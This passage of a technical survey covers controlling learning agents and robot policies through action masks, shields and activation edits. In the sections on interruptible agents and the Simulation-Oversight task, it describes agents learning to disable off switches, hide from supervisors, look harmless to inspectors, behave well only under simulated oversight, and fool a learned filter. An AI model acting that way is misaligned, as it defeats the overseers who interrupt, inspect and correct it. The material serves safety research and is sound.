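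An editor could also try to stop the agent from revising its plan. When a route runs into a wall, the network produces negative values there, which spread back along the route and erase it. Taufeeque and colleagues made those values positive in one large level, and the network kept a plan that ran straight through the wall. They repeated the change in 512 levels, at moments when the agent was about to drop a step from its route. The step survived in 85.1% of cases in the channels that hold moves more than about ten steps ahead, and in 48.9% of cases in the channels that hold nearer moves. The same change might protect an edited route from replanning, but the agent would also no longer be able to discard routes that it cannot follow.

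## Blocking or replacing the agent's actions

An action mask changes the network's output, whereas even changes to a robot's motor pathway act inside the network. The mask sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. An agent that keeps replanning can rebuild a route that someone has edited out of its plan, but it can't do this if the edit comes after the network has finished computing.

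Suppose a network gives four actions the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, which the softmax formula turns into probabilities of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. To forbid the first action, programmers usually replace its score with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000. The probabilities become about 0, 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the score is replaced after the network has computed it, no redundant pathway in the network can restore the first action.

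Masking an action doesn't remove the goal that made it attractive, so the agent may still reach the same end by permitted steps. The remaining actions keep their relative odds, so the agent chooses among them by the network's existing ranking, which may be poor. If the agent used to take the forbidden action 99.9% of the time, the mask makes every other action 1,000 times as likely, although the agent has had little practice with any of them.

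### A detour around one blocked step

An agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid three squares wide and two squares high. A coin lies in the bottom right corner, and the square between them has wet paint on it. Without intervention, the agent goes right twice. To protect the paint, a developer blocks "right" on the starting square. Two four-step routes to the coin remain. One goes up, right, right and down. The other goes up, right, down and right, which crosses the paint. To protect the paint on every route, the developer would need to block every step that leads onto the painted square. Keeping the agent from the coin would likewise mean blocking both steps that lead onto the coin's square.

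An agent whose best action is blocked may stall instead of taking a detour if it still expects that action to be available on the next turn. Suppose it values each action at $0.9^n$, where $n$ is the number of steps it expects to take to reach the coin, including that action. Going right is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and going up is worth $0.9^4 = 0.66$. Walking into the wall on its left is worth $0.9^3 = 0.73$, because it wastes one step and the agent expects to need two more. If "right" is masked and the agent always takes the available action it values most, it will walk into the wall forever, since nothing changes between turns. If its values took the mask into account, walking into the wall would be worth only $0.9^5 = 0.59$, and the agent would go up.

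### Training behind a mask

Agents trained with a mask in place can learn values or habits that fit it. Game developers often train agents this way to rule out illegal moves. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) examines whether the usual training signal remains correct when a mask outside the network changes its action probabilities. Policy gradient methods adjust the weights to make an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it, and this requires the gradient of the action's log-probability.

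The proof relies on the mask being differentiable. In any given state, the mask either passes a score through unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The masked probabilities are therefore a differentiable function of the network's weights, so the standard policy gradient theorem applies to the masked policy. For example, suppose four actions have equal scores, and the agent takes the first and receives a reward of 1. Without a mask, the gradient with respect to the scores is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). With the third action masked, it is (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33). The third entry is zero, so the mask blocks that action without training the agent to choose or avoid it.

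The main alternative to blocking invalid actions is to let the agent try them and subtract a penalty from its reward. Huang and Ontañón compared the two methods in a small strategy game where an agent earns points by harvesting resources. To act, the agent must first pick a unit by its map position, and usually only two positions hold a usable unit. A random pick is valid one time in eight on a 4×4 map but only one time in 288 on a 24×24 map. The table gives the average score over four training runs. The penalty column shows the best of four penalty sizes, one of which was zero.

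| Map | Penalty | Mask | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 33.53 |
| 10×10 | 0.50 | 40.00 | 25.93 |
| 16×16 | 1.00 | 40.00 | 17.32 |
| 24×24 | 0.50 | 40.00 | 17.37 |

Penalties usually stopped the invalid actions, but on the larger maps the penalized agents learned to do almost nothing useful. Agents trained with a mask found their first reward within the first 0.1% of training on every map. Once the mask was removed, these agents still harvested some resources, but on the two largest maps they picked an empty position 150 to 165 times in a game of at most 200 steps.

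Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, offer an explanation for the trouble with unmasked training. Take the action "descend" in Craftax, which works only on a staircase. Each time the agent tries it elsewhere and gains nothing, training makes it less likely. The network uses the same weights in every state, so the action also becomes less likely on staircases that the agent hasn't reached yet. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the probability of the action in such a state is at most

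$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of actions and $K_T$ is the total downward push after $T$ updates. In their experiments, the probability of descending on a staircase started at 1 in 43 and fell below 1 in 10,000 within 50 million frames. It then stayed below 1 in 100 for more than 100 million frames. The same spillover could affect a developer who penalizes an action because it is dangerous in one place. The agent may stop taking it in places where it is harmless or necessary, and a mask avoids this.

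But an agent trained with a mask can become dependent on it. In the strongest architecture that Zabounidis and colleagues tested, the average return in Craftax was 45.6 with the mask and −0.9 without it, a much larger drop than in the strategy game. Their masks also block dangerous actions, such as walking into lava, so the agent may never have had to learn to avoid them. The researchers attribute the drop to the network's internal features, which barely distinguished states where an action was valid from states where it wasn't. When they also trained the network to predict validity, it could supply its own mask, and the return without the original mask was 43.2. A developer who can't guarantee that a mask will always be running has good reason to train such a predictor or to test the agent without the mask before release.

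### When training rewards avoiding the override

In these games, the masked actions would have gained the agent nothing. A safety mask often blocks actions that would earn reward, so training may favor ways around the mask.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the robot gets no reward. If we treat each trip as a single choice, the average reward for going outside is 0.5, so a robot that learns from the rewards it receives will stay indoors. The person wanted only to protect the robot from the rain, but the interruptions changed the task that the robot learns. In other settings, an agent could learn to disable the button that stops it.

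Two standard learning methods respond differently. Both keep a table $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the long-run reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. After the agent takes an action, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, they move the estimate toward a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'_{\text{next}})$$

Here $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $a'_{\text{next}}$ is the action that the agent takes next. Once outside, the robot can carry a box, worth 1, or shut down, worth 0. Q-learning's target uses the value of the better action, so going outside is worth 1, apart from discounting, however often the person steps in. Sarsa's target uses the value of the action the robot actually takes, which averages 0.5. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning comes to behave as if nobody will ever interrupt it again,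 and that Sarsa does not. They fixed Sarsa by drawing the next action in its target from the robot's own policy, even when the person has forced a different one.

Their proof assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, which a perfect mask prevents. They therefore let interruptions fail with a probability that shrinks toward zero over time. If interruptions never fail, Q-learning can adapt to them too. In the grid with the wet paint, suppose the estimate for the masked step starts at zero. The agent never takes the step, so the estimate stays at zero, and the agent learns the detour.

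Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this analysis to overrides of any kind. The usual model of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, specifies the states, actions, rewards and chances of moving from one state to another. Their modified-action version adds a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that the agent executes action $a$ in state $s$ when its intended policy is $\pi$. These probabilities make up the executed policy. $P_A$ can describe an action mask or a damaged motor. Because it depends on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who inspects the network before letting it act.

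An agent that would get more reward without an override can learn to weaken its effect in two ways. It can move to states where the override matters less, for instance by hiding from the supervisor or disabling an off switch. It can also change its policy so that the override doesn't trigger, for instance by making its network look harmless to anyone who inspects it. Langlois and Everitt call the tendency to learn the first an adversarial state incentive and the tendency to learn the second an adversarial policy incentive.

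Methods that directly maximize reward, such as evolution strategies, create both incentives because they keep the policy variations that get more reward, and that reward depends on $P_A$. Q-learning creates neither, since its equation doesn't contain $P_A$. The repaired Sarsa, which Langlois and Everitt call Virtual Sarsa, behaves like Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa, which uses the executed next action, accounts for future overrides but not for the one that may affect the current choice, so it creates only the incentive to change the state.

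### An agent that behaves while a supervisor simulates it

Langlois and Everitt built a small task called Simulation-Oversight to show the difference. The agent chooses whether to work in reality or in a simulation, and 10% of the time it gets the other one. Completing the task as intended earns 2 points in reality and 0 in the simulation. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 3 in reality and 1 in the simulation. If the agent is in reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort, which reduces its reward by 3.

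The researchers trained agents 100 times with each of four methods, and a given method produced the same policy every time. The average rewards in the table follow from the rules of the task. The last two columns come from two grid worlds that earlier researchers designed.

| Method | Policy in Simulation-Oversight | Average reward | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
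| Q-learning | Chooses reality, exploits in both | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Chooses reality, exploits in both | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Chooses simulation, exploits in both | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Chooses reality, exploits only there | 2.7 | Yes | No |

An honest agent that always completed the task would earn 1.8. The evolution strategy earned more by behaving well in the simulation and exploiting the flaw in reality, although it needed far more training data to learn this. Q-learning kept trying to exploit the flaw and getting caught. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable here, despite earning the least, because the supervisor can tell from their failures that the reward is flawed.

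An agent that ignores overrides can fail to avoid things that impair it. In the whisky task, the agent can earn a small reward by drinking a bottle of whisky on its path, after which random actions replace its own 90% of the time. Agents trained with the methods that leave the off switch alone also drink the whisky, because they ignore the later random actions. Developers can choose which changes to its actions an agent should learn about. If the algorithm records the action the agent intended, the agent will treat the whisky's effects as a fact about the world and learn to avoid the bottle. This fails when the override also depends on what the agent would do in other states, as the supervisor's override does in Simulation-Oversight.

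The four methods don't include the policy gradient methods that developers commonly use to train neural networks. Langlois and Everitt tested one of these, REINFORCE, separately. It behaved unlike all the others, and they left a full account to later work. Huang and Ontañón proved that when the algorithm knows the mask, the gradient points toward more reward for the executed policy. The agent should therefore learn detours around the mask, and may also learn to reach states where the mask forbids less.

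Huang and Ontañón also tried sampling actions from the masked probabilities while computing the gradient from the unmasked ones, as could happen when a developer adds a mask without accounting for it in the learning algorithm. The agents still learned the task, but their policies changed abruptly between updates. On the largest map, they took 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for correct masking.

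### Shields on robots that no longer learn

A shield is a program that checks each action a finished agent tries to take and blocks or replaces the dangerous ones. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) tested one on agents that move through simulated buildings by following written directions, such as to go downstairs and stop at the kitchen table. Six published agents hit something in 38.5% to 56.8% of the runs that counted as successes. The usual simulator settings let agents slide along walls, which had hidden the problem. When the researchers made collisions stop the agent, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points.

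Their shield uses depth images and the agent's recent movements, but nothing inside the network. It blocks a forward step that would bring the agent within 5 centimeters of an obstacle, or that repeats a step that has already failed from the same position. The shield then turns the agent toward the nearest clear direction, moves it one step and returns control. It doesn't use the agent's next choice, as a plain mask would, because the researchers found that the choices the agent ranked close behind were rarely safe.

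With sliding disabled, the shield cut the number of colliding steps by 62% to 98% across five agents and raised their success rates by 6.9 to 29.3 points. Success rates rose because unshielded agents often pressed against the same obstacle repeatedly, and the shield got them moving. With sliding enabled, success rates stayed the same, and the share of successes without any collision rose by 4.1 to 12.4 points.

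Small trials on physical robots also found that shields can improve safety without reducing task success. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), a robot succeeded in 61.1% of 18 runs both with and without a shield, but the shield reduced collisions from 27.8% of runs to none. The shield intervened in only 7.8% of steps. It used its own obstacle sensor, so it kept working when the robot's estimate of its position was wrong. In *CarryOn* (2026), a robot had learned to move a carrot with nothing in the way. After the researchers added an obstacle, the robot finished the task without touching it in all 20 attempts with a shield and in none of 20 without one.

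These robots had no reason to resist the shield, because a route around the obstacle served their goal just as well. The trials provide little evidence about shields that block an agent from its goal.

### What makes a mask safe

A mask is only as good as its list of forbidden actions. Many shields for robot arms guard the gripper, which leaves the wrist and forearm free to knock things over. Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, extended the protection to all three for a vision-language-action policy called π0.5. An arm moves continuously, so the shield adjusts each movement instead of choosing from a list. In simplified form, it solves

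$$u^* = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h_k(u) + 10\,h_k \ge 0 \ \text{ for every guarded part } k$$

where $u_{\text{policy}}$ is the movement that the policy asks for, $h_k$ is the gap between part $k$ of the arm and the hazard, and $\dot h_k(u)$ is how fast movement $u$ widens that gap. The arm does what the policy wants as nearly as it can, but each part must approach more slowly as its gap shrinks, and may not approach at all once the gap is zero.

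Across six simulated conditions, most with a moving hazard, collisions fell from 65.62% of runs to 27.27%. The share of runs that finished the task without a collision rose from 29.35% to 50.43%. The shield also made the agent somewhat less competent. For example, in the condition where the hazard moved 150 millimeters away, overall task success fell from 65.38% to 58.49%. On a physical arm, contact with the hazard fell from 11 of 16 runs to 3 of 16.

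Some collisions remain, so this shield is far less certain than a mask in a grid. It doesn't protect the elbow or upper arm, and it relies on an estimate of where the hazard is. When no movement satisfies every constraint, it lets the policy's original movement through. The shield that Pham and colleagues built also allows flagged steps after three depth-based vetoes in a row, until the agent proposes an unflagged one, because further vetoes might trap the agent. Stopping is safer than allowing a movement that fails the shield's checks if the agent can stop safely, as a robot arm usually can when the hazard is stationary.

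Even a complete list of forbidden actions won't prevent a bad result if a permitted action also leads to it. For example, a language model that is forbidden to use the command for deleting files can still overwrite a file with an empty one. A capable agent will probably find more of these alternatives than a weak one. Shields for robots partly avoid this problem because they check whether any movement is predicted to cause contact with an obstacle. The developer could similarly block the result by making the file read-only. Blocking results is harder when nobody can list the bad ones or recognize them in advance.

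The last condition concerns learning. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Agents* that a trained policy with frozen weights generally won't adapt when its actions start to have different effects, but that training under the new effects would produce a different policy. Adding a mask after training is therefore safer in this respect than training with the mask in place, although the agent may stall where one trained with the mask would find a detour. Frozen weights offer less protection when an agent can react to what it observes. For example, a language model that reads "permission denied" may try another command without further training.

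If training must continue under the mask, the safest arrangement is one in which the agent gets no extra reward for escaping it. The strategy game met this condition because the masked moves were useless. Where the forbidden action would increase reward, developers can use a method that ignores overrides, provided that they also address its failure to account for damage. The agent may also learn to exploit the filter. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which a trained network decided which actions to block, and the agent learned to produce inputs that fooled it.

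## Editing the goal pathway or the motor pathway of a robot policy

A shield corrects a robot's movement after the policy has chosen it. Many vision-language-action policies can also be edited earlier, because one network processes the camera images and the instruction, and a second turns the result into movements. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) edited both networks in several such policies. Editing the motor network gave more control over the arm, but the arm's movements then depended little on what was in front of it.

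### Two networks in one policy

π0.5, the policy that Agarwal and Raghunathan shielded, processes images and words with a vision-language model called PaliGemma. A smaller transformer with 18 layers, the action expert, reads PaliGemma's activations and produces the next 50 movements together. It starts from random noise $\varepsilon$ and turns the noise into usable movements in ten steps, a method called flow matching. If $v_n$ is the correction that the expert computes at step $n$, the finished sequence is

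$$a = \varepsilon + \sum_{n=1}^{10} v_n$$

SmolVLA, a much smaller policy, has the same two parts, but its action expert's layers alternate between reading from the vision-language model and processing the planned movements. GR00T N1.5, built for humanoid robots, has a few extra layers between the two networks. OpenVLA-OFT and X-VLA have no separate action expert.

Grant and colleagues argue that the vision-language model selects the goal and the expert generates the motor program. Their probes support only a difference of degree between the two. In π0.5, a classifier identified the current goal with up to 76.4% accuracy from the activations of PaliGemma, the vision-language model, and up to 66.4% from the expert's. In SmolVLA, probes recovered the robot's physical state about 4.5 times as well from the expert as from the vision-language model.

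### Replaying one task during another

The main experiment extends activation patching from one forward pass to a whole episode. In LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks, the researchers recorded the expert's activations while π0.5 successfully carried out task A. They then started task B, with its own scene and instruction, and at every time step $t$ overwrote the expert's activations with the recorded ones:

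$$H_t^{B,(\ell)} \leftarrow H_t^{A,(\ell)} \qquad \text{for layers } \ell = 16, 17$$

To score the result, they compared the direction of the arm's movement with its direction in ordinary runs of the two tasks:

$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t^{\text{injected}}, a_t^A) - \cos(a_t^{\text{injected}}, a_t^B)$$

A positive $\Delta_t$ means the movement looks more like task A. The override rate is the share of cases that favor A, after excluding near-ties, where $\Delta_t$ lies between −0.05 and 0.05. For example, a case with cosines of 0.90 and 0.30 counts as an override, while one with cosines of 0.50 and 0.47 is excluded.

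| Policy | Override rate (%) | With near-ties included (%) | Success at task B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 2.6 |
| X-VLA | 99.8 | 39.5 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4 | 77.9 | 5.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0 | 6.7 (different measure) | 0.0 |
| SmolVLA | 52.1 | 52.1 | 0.0 |

The π0.5 figure comes from 1,968 episodes and hardly depends on how near-ties are treated, since they made up only 0.3% of its steps. In X-VLA they made up 60%, so the 99.8% covers a minority of its steps. For GR00T, the 6.7% comes from comparing the robot's hand velocity instead of the policy's action outputs. Near-ties were rare on that measure, so the change of measure probably explains most of the drop. Whether GR00T followed the injected task therefore depends on the measure used.

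SmolVLA's 52.1% is the average of two edits, 78.6% for injecting into the expert and 25.6% for injecting into the vision-language model. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to the way its two networks alternate. But the edit was also weaker than in π0.5, where they replaced the whole residual stream. In SmolVLA, for technical reasons, they replaced only the output of each layer's feed-forward block.

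A control with random directions of the same size, again in π0.5, gave an override rate of 45.5% over 200 episodes, close to the 50% expected by chance, so the content of the recording matters for where the arm goes. The random edit still cut success at task B from 95% to 30% in one group of tasks and from 92% to zero in another. The order of the recording matters less, since shuffling the recorded steps lowered the override rate only from 100% to 87.0%. A shuffled recording is not a workable plan for task A, so a high override rate doesn't show that the arm carried out the injected task.

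### A moved block on a real arm

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm, after training π0.5 on seven tabletop tasks, including putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a gray block on a blue one. When they injected the block-stacking activations, the arm went for the blocks in 26 of 26 runs, even though the instruction was to put the toy in the bowl. When they injected the toy activations under the block-stacking instruction, the arm put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 runs, and in the other eight it reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. Without injection, the arm never switched tasks, and random directions produced one apparent switch in 48 runs.

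The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimeters from its position in the recording. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the old position, where it closed its gripper on empty air or, if another block was there, picked up that block instead. They conclude that the expert holds motor programs tied to absolute coordinates in the workspace, and that this explains why such policies fail when objects move. On one benchmark, moving the objects cuts π0.5's success rate from 92–98% to 8–38%.

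The 50 runs are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they appear. The expert's layers are numbered from 0, so layers 16 and 17 are its last two, and overwriting them fixes every correction $v_n$. If the new run starts from noise $\varepsilon'$, its movements are

$$a' = \varepsilon' + \sum_{n=1}^{10} v_n = a + (\varepsilon' - \varepsilon)$$

On the physical arm, the researchers also copied the noise, so $a'$ equals $a$. They confirm in an appendix that the match is exact in simulation. The arm was playing back recorded movements, which would lead to the old position no matter how flexibly the policy had behaved when it produced them. Without the injection, the same policy reached for the moved object when given the instruction for that task.

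Partial injection reveals more about the policy because part of the signal still comes from the live scene. When the researchers mixed recorded and live activations equally, π0.5 followed the injected task in 34 of 35 simulated episodes. When only a quarter of the mix was recorded, it followed the injected task in just 4 episodes, but its successes at the instructed task still fell from 34 to 19. A weak edit can therefore disrupt the original task without getting the policy to perform the new one.

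In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested the coordinate explanation without injecting anything. When they moved the target object by 10 centimeters, π0.5 generally followed it. When they swapped two objects, the arm often went to the target's usual place and so to the wrong object. In nine trials they both swapped and shifted the objects, and each time the arm tracked the wrong object to its new position. The policy seems to choose its target by habit and then use vision to reach it, so the goal pathway is a natural place to edit.

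### Restoring a goal without an instruction

To test whether the vision-language model selects the goal, Grant and colleagues took the instruction away and tried to restore its effect by editing activations. They replaced it with filler words of the same length, in scenes where the robot could do several things. They then tried three edits at the positions where the instruction had been:

- A patch inserts the average activations recorded under the true instruction.
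- A per-position edit adds the average difference between the true instruction and the filler, computed separately for each position.
- A single-direction edit averages those differences into one steering vector and adds it at every position.

In X-VLA, the edit also had to cover the image positions, because the model spreads information from the instruction into them. The table shows successes at the chosen task.

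| Condition | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True instruction | 139/150 | 46/50 | 86/90 | 91/100 | 30/30 |
| Filler, no edit | 12/150 | 0/50 | 2/90 | 3/100 | 6/30 |
| Patch | 137/150 | 44/50 | – | – | – |
| Per-position edit | – | 26/50 | 50/90 | 93/100 | 8/30 |
| Single direction | 113/150 | 0/150 | – | – | – |
| Random direction | 6/150 | 0/150 | 3/90 | 10/100 | 6/30 |
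| Edit for another task | 2/150 | 1/150 | 0/90 | 0/100 | 0/30 |

An edit restored the goal in four of the five policies. In OpenVLA-OFT, which processes images, words and actions in one network, the edit did no better than a random direction. These runs are also good evidence of competence, because a run counted as successful only if the robot finished the task in a live scene. The expert still received current camera information and worked out the movements itself.

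It is less clear how much the edit changes a goal. In π0.5, it worked at layers 2 and 5 of PaliGemma but not at layers 9 and 13. At such early layers, the activations at the instruction's positions probably still represent the words themselves. A patch there may just put the instruction back, which is closer to editing an input than to changing a goal the network has formed. The single direction's success is harder to explain this way. It recovered 113 of 150 runs, even though it adds the same vector everywhere and so can't restore the separate words in order.

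The edit also supplied a missing goal that the policy could already pursue, while the injections into the expert had to overcome a different instruction. Chen and colleagues tested conflicting goals at the point where the two networks meet, replacing the information that the expert receives from the vision-language model with a version computed from another task's instruction and first camera image. In π0.5, the arm ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none without the edit. In a newer GR00T model, it did so in 121 of 200. Success at the original task fell from 200 of 200 to zero in both models, and neither ever completed the new task. The replacement came from a single early image, so the expert could no longer follow the scene through the vision-language model. An edit to the goal pathway can therefore also keep the robot from seeing the current scene if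 it replaces visual information along with the goal.

A more selective edit inside π0.5's expert had the opposite problem. Grant and colleagues found 20 of its 1,024 activation dimensions that helped distinguish goals, and replaced only those with values from another task. In three of the five task pairs, the robot still completed its original task every time. They take this as evidence that goals and movements are separable. But replacing 15 dimensions linked to movement was similarly harmless, so small edits at this layer may have little effect.

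### Why the strongest control is not the safest

In SmolVLA, injecting into the expert overrode the instruction about three times as often as injecting into the vision-language model. Editing the expert made the arm reach for the wrong place, while editing the vision-language model usually made it stall until time ran out. Grant and colleagues saw the same tendency in π0.5 and GR00T, though they measured it most fully in SmolVLA.

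Overwriting the end of π0.5's expert is powerful and hard to bypass because the policy can no longer react. No later layer can correct the movement, and new camera images have no effect while the injection lasts. If someone puts a hand where the block used to be, the policy can't steer around it, so the arm would need an external shield. Grant and colleagues also warn that anyone able to write to a deployed policy's activations could reroute a robot without retraining it. Stopping is usually the safer failure, although a stalled arm can also be dangerous, for example if it is holding something over a person.

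Editing the goal pathway is safer only while that pathway still controls the arm. In π0.5, the scene often determines the task, and the wording of the instruction has little effect. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 runs. The instruction's influence also fades during a task. In *Causeway*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave robots a new instruction partway through another task. As the hand approached an object, the new instruction's effect on the next movement fell to between a tenth and a hundredth of its earlier size, or less. An edit that only imitates a new instruction would probably come too late at that point.

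Causeway, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, instead edits the activations that produce movements, but without replacing them. The researchers choose a hand position from which the robot normally starts the new task successfully. Let $J(a)$ be how far the planned movements $a$ go toward that position, and let $\delta$ be a vector added to the activations for all the planned movements. The edit uses the direction in which $J$ rises fastest:

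$$\hat g = \frac{\nabla_\delta J(a(\delta))}{\lVert \nabla_\delta J(a(\delta)) \rVert}$$

The method recomputes this direction as the hand moves and stops editing when the hand is close enough. The policy then does the new task by itself. Across three policies and 71 pairs of tasks, the success rate after a switch rose from 3–26% to 47–65%. The motor pathway is therefore not always a bad place to edit. It matters whether the edit leaves the policy's own computation running and whether it ends before the task requires precise contact. However, $J$ rewards only movement toward the chosen position, so a shield against collisions would still be useful.

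### Redundant features and fragile layers

An editor could remove a single feature instead of replacing a whole layer. Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders on the five policies, found features linked to concepts such as "open" or "bowl", and removed them one at a time. The table gives the share of concept and task combinations in which success did not change at all.

| Policy | No effect (%) |
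|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 28 |
| π0.5 | 54 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 59 |
| X-VLA | 82 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92 |

The researchers take this as a sign that several features represent each concept redundantly. Some of the removed features may also have been irrelevant to the task. Removing related features together would help distinguish the two explanations, as it did for the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

The policies were redundant in some places but fragile in others. In most layers of π0.5's expert and of GR00T's action network, at least 40% of feature removals lowered success by 50 percentage points or more. In the other three policies, fewer than 10% of removals had that effect in nearly every layer. Removing even a promising feature from π0.5's expert is therefore risky, since it may do nothing or may disable the robot.

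The tool used to find features can itself damage the policy's performance. One type of autoencoder averaged π0.5's activations over the 50 planned movements before reconstructing them. It accounted for more than 95% of the variation in its data, but putting its output back into the expert cut success from 89.9% to 3.3%. Averaging erased the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

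### Changing how the arm moves

A developer may want the robot to do the same task more slowly or lift an object higher. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for neurons related to such qualities. In a transformer's feed-forward layers, each neuron $i$ adds a fixed vector $w_i$ to the residual stream, multiplied by an activation $f_i(x)$ that depends on the input:

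$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i$$

The researchers labeled each neuron by the words whose scores its vector raised most. They then clamped the activations of a small group, such as those for "slow", to a constant. In simulated tasks with OpenVLA, an earlier relative of OpenVLA-OFT, clamping "fast" neurons produced on average 27.73% more hand movement than clamping "slow" ones. Clamping "up" neurons in the second half of the network moved the hand about 12 times as far along the measured axis as clamping those in the first half.

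On a physical arm running a version of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, clamping six "low" neurons lowered the hand's path, and clamping "slow" neurons produced smaller movements. Clamping "high" and "fast" neurons changed little, perhaps because the arm already moved high and fast by default. Clamping random neurons also had little effect, and adding the words to the instruction worked less well than clamping. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unedited policy's movements while the edited versions computed what they would have done at each moment, so the test doesn't show how the arm would behave if its slower movements changed what it observed next.

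Other edits change the action network's activations in proportion to their current values. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) multiplies the activations of one layer by $(1-\beta)I + \beta C$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, $C$ is a steering matrix and $\beta$ sets the strength of $C$. Grant and colleagues describe a method of this kind that pushes a layer's activations toward those typical of successful runs and improves the robot's performance on its assigned task.

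### Adjusting the edit as the robot moves

A constant edit pushes just as hard while the arm crosses an empty table as while it lowers a mug into a microwave. In one example from Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, constant steering toward greater height made the arm hit the top of the microwave. Their alternative measures the robot's height or speed at each step and adjusts the edit. If $g_t$ is the gap between the target and the measured value at step $t$, and $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ are fixed weights, the strength of the edit is

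$$s_t = k_1 g_t + k_2\,(g_0 + g_1 + \dots + g_t) + k_3\,(g_t - g_{t-1})$$

In this PID controller, the first term responds to the present gap, the second to a gap that persists, and the third to how quickly the gap is changing. The researchers kept $s_t$ between 0 and 20. They trained a second controller by reinforcement learning, separately for each task, with rewards for both steering and finishing the task.

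The table averages their results with OpenVLA over the four groups of LIBERO tasks. The fixed edits are constant clamps like those of Häon and colleagues.

| Edit | Success, height steering (%) | Mean height (m) | Success, speed steering (%) | Mean speed (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 0.79 | 71.4 | 14.2 |
| Fixed at 5 | 70.8 | 0.79 | 71.6 | 14.4 |
| Fixed at 10 | 71.3 | 0.79 | 57.9 | 14.1 |
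| Fixed at 20 | 27.4 | 0.76 | 1.8 | 12.3 |
| PID controller | 71.0 | 0.79 | 72.5 | 14.3 |
| Learned controller | 73.9 | 0.79 | 76.1 | 14.2 |

With both controllers, the robot could still do its tasks, but the height and speed of its arm hardly changed. The target speed was 30 centimeters per second, and the arm stayed near 14. For height, Babu and colleagues prefer to measure how long and how far the hand stays above a threshold, because an average includes the time spent grasping near the table. That measure rose by at most 8% in any group of tasks. The weakest fixed edit preserved success about as well as the controllers did, so their advantage is large mainly in comparison with the strongest fixed edit. The learned controller's higher success may also come from its reward for finishing the task, which is unrelated to steering.

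A second set of simulated tasks gives better evidence for feedback. The learned controller raised average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 centimeters per second while the success rate rose from 40% to 48.9%. The strongest fixed edit reached 25.2 centimeters per second, but the success rate fell to 14.9%.

Feedback can also come from the activations themselves. In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) steered policies that predict future camera images as well as movements. They computed steering vectors from pairs of normal and disturbed inputs to help the policies cope with a shifted camera, an unusual starting gripper position, or noisy images. The fixed version adds the same vector every time, while the feedback version measures how strongly the desired feature is already present and corrects the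 shortfall. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Policy and disturbance | No edit | Fixed edit | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy, shifted camera | 46.0 | 49.3 | 59.3 |
| Cosmos-Policy, gripper position | 61.3 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| Cosmos-Policy, noisy images | 26.7 | 67.3 | 58.7 |
| LingBot-VA, shifted camera | 48.0 | 41.0 | 51.0 |
| LingBot-VA, gripper position | 72.0 | 72.0 | 75.0 |
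| LingBot-VA, noisy images | 59.0 | 38.0 | 56.0 |

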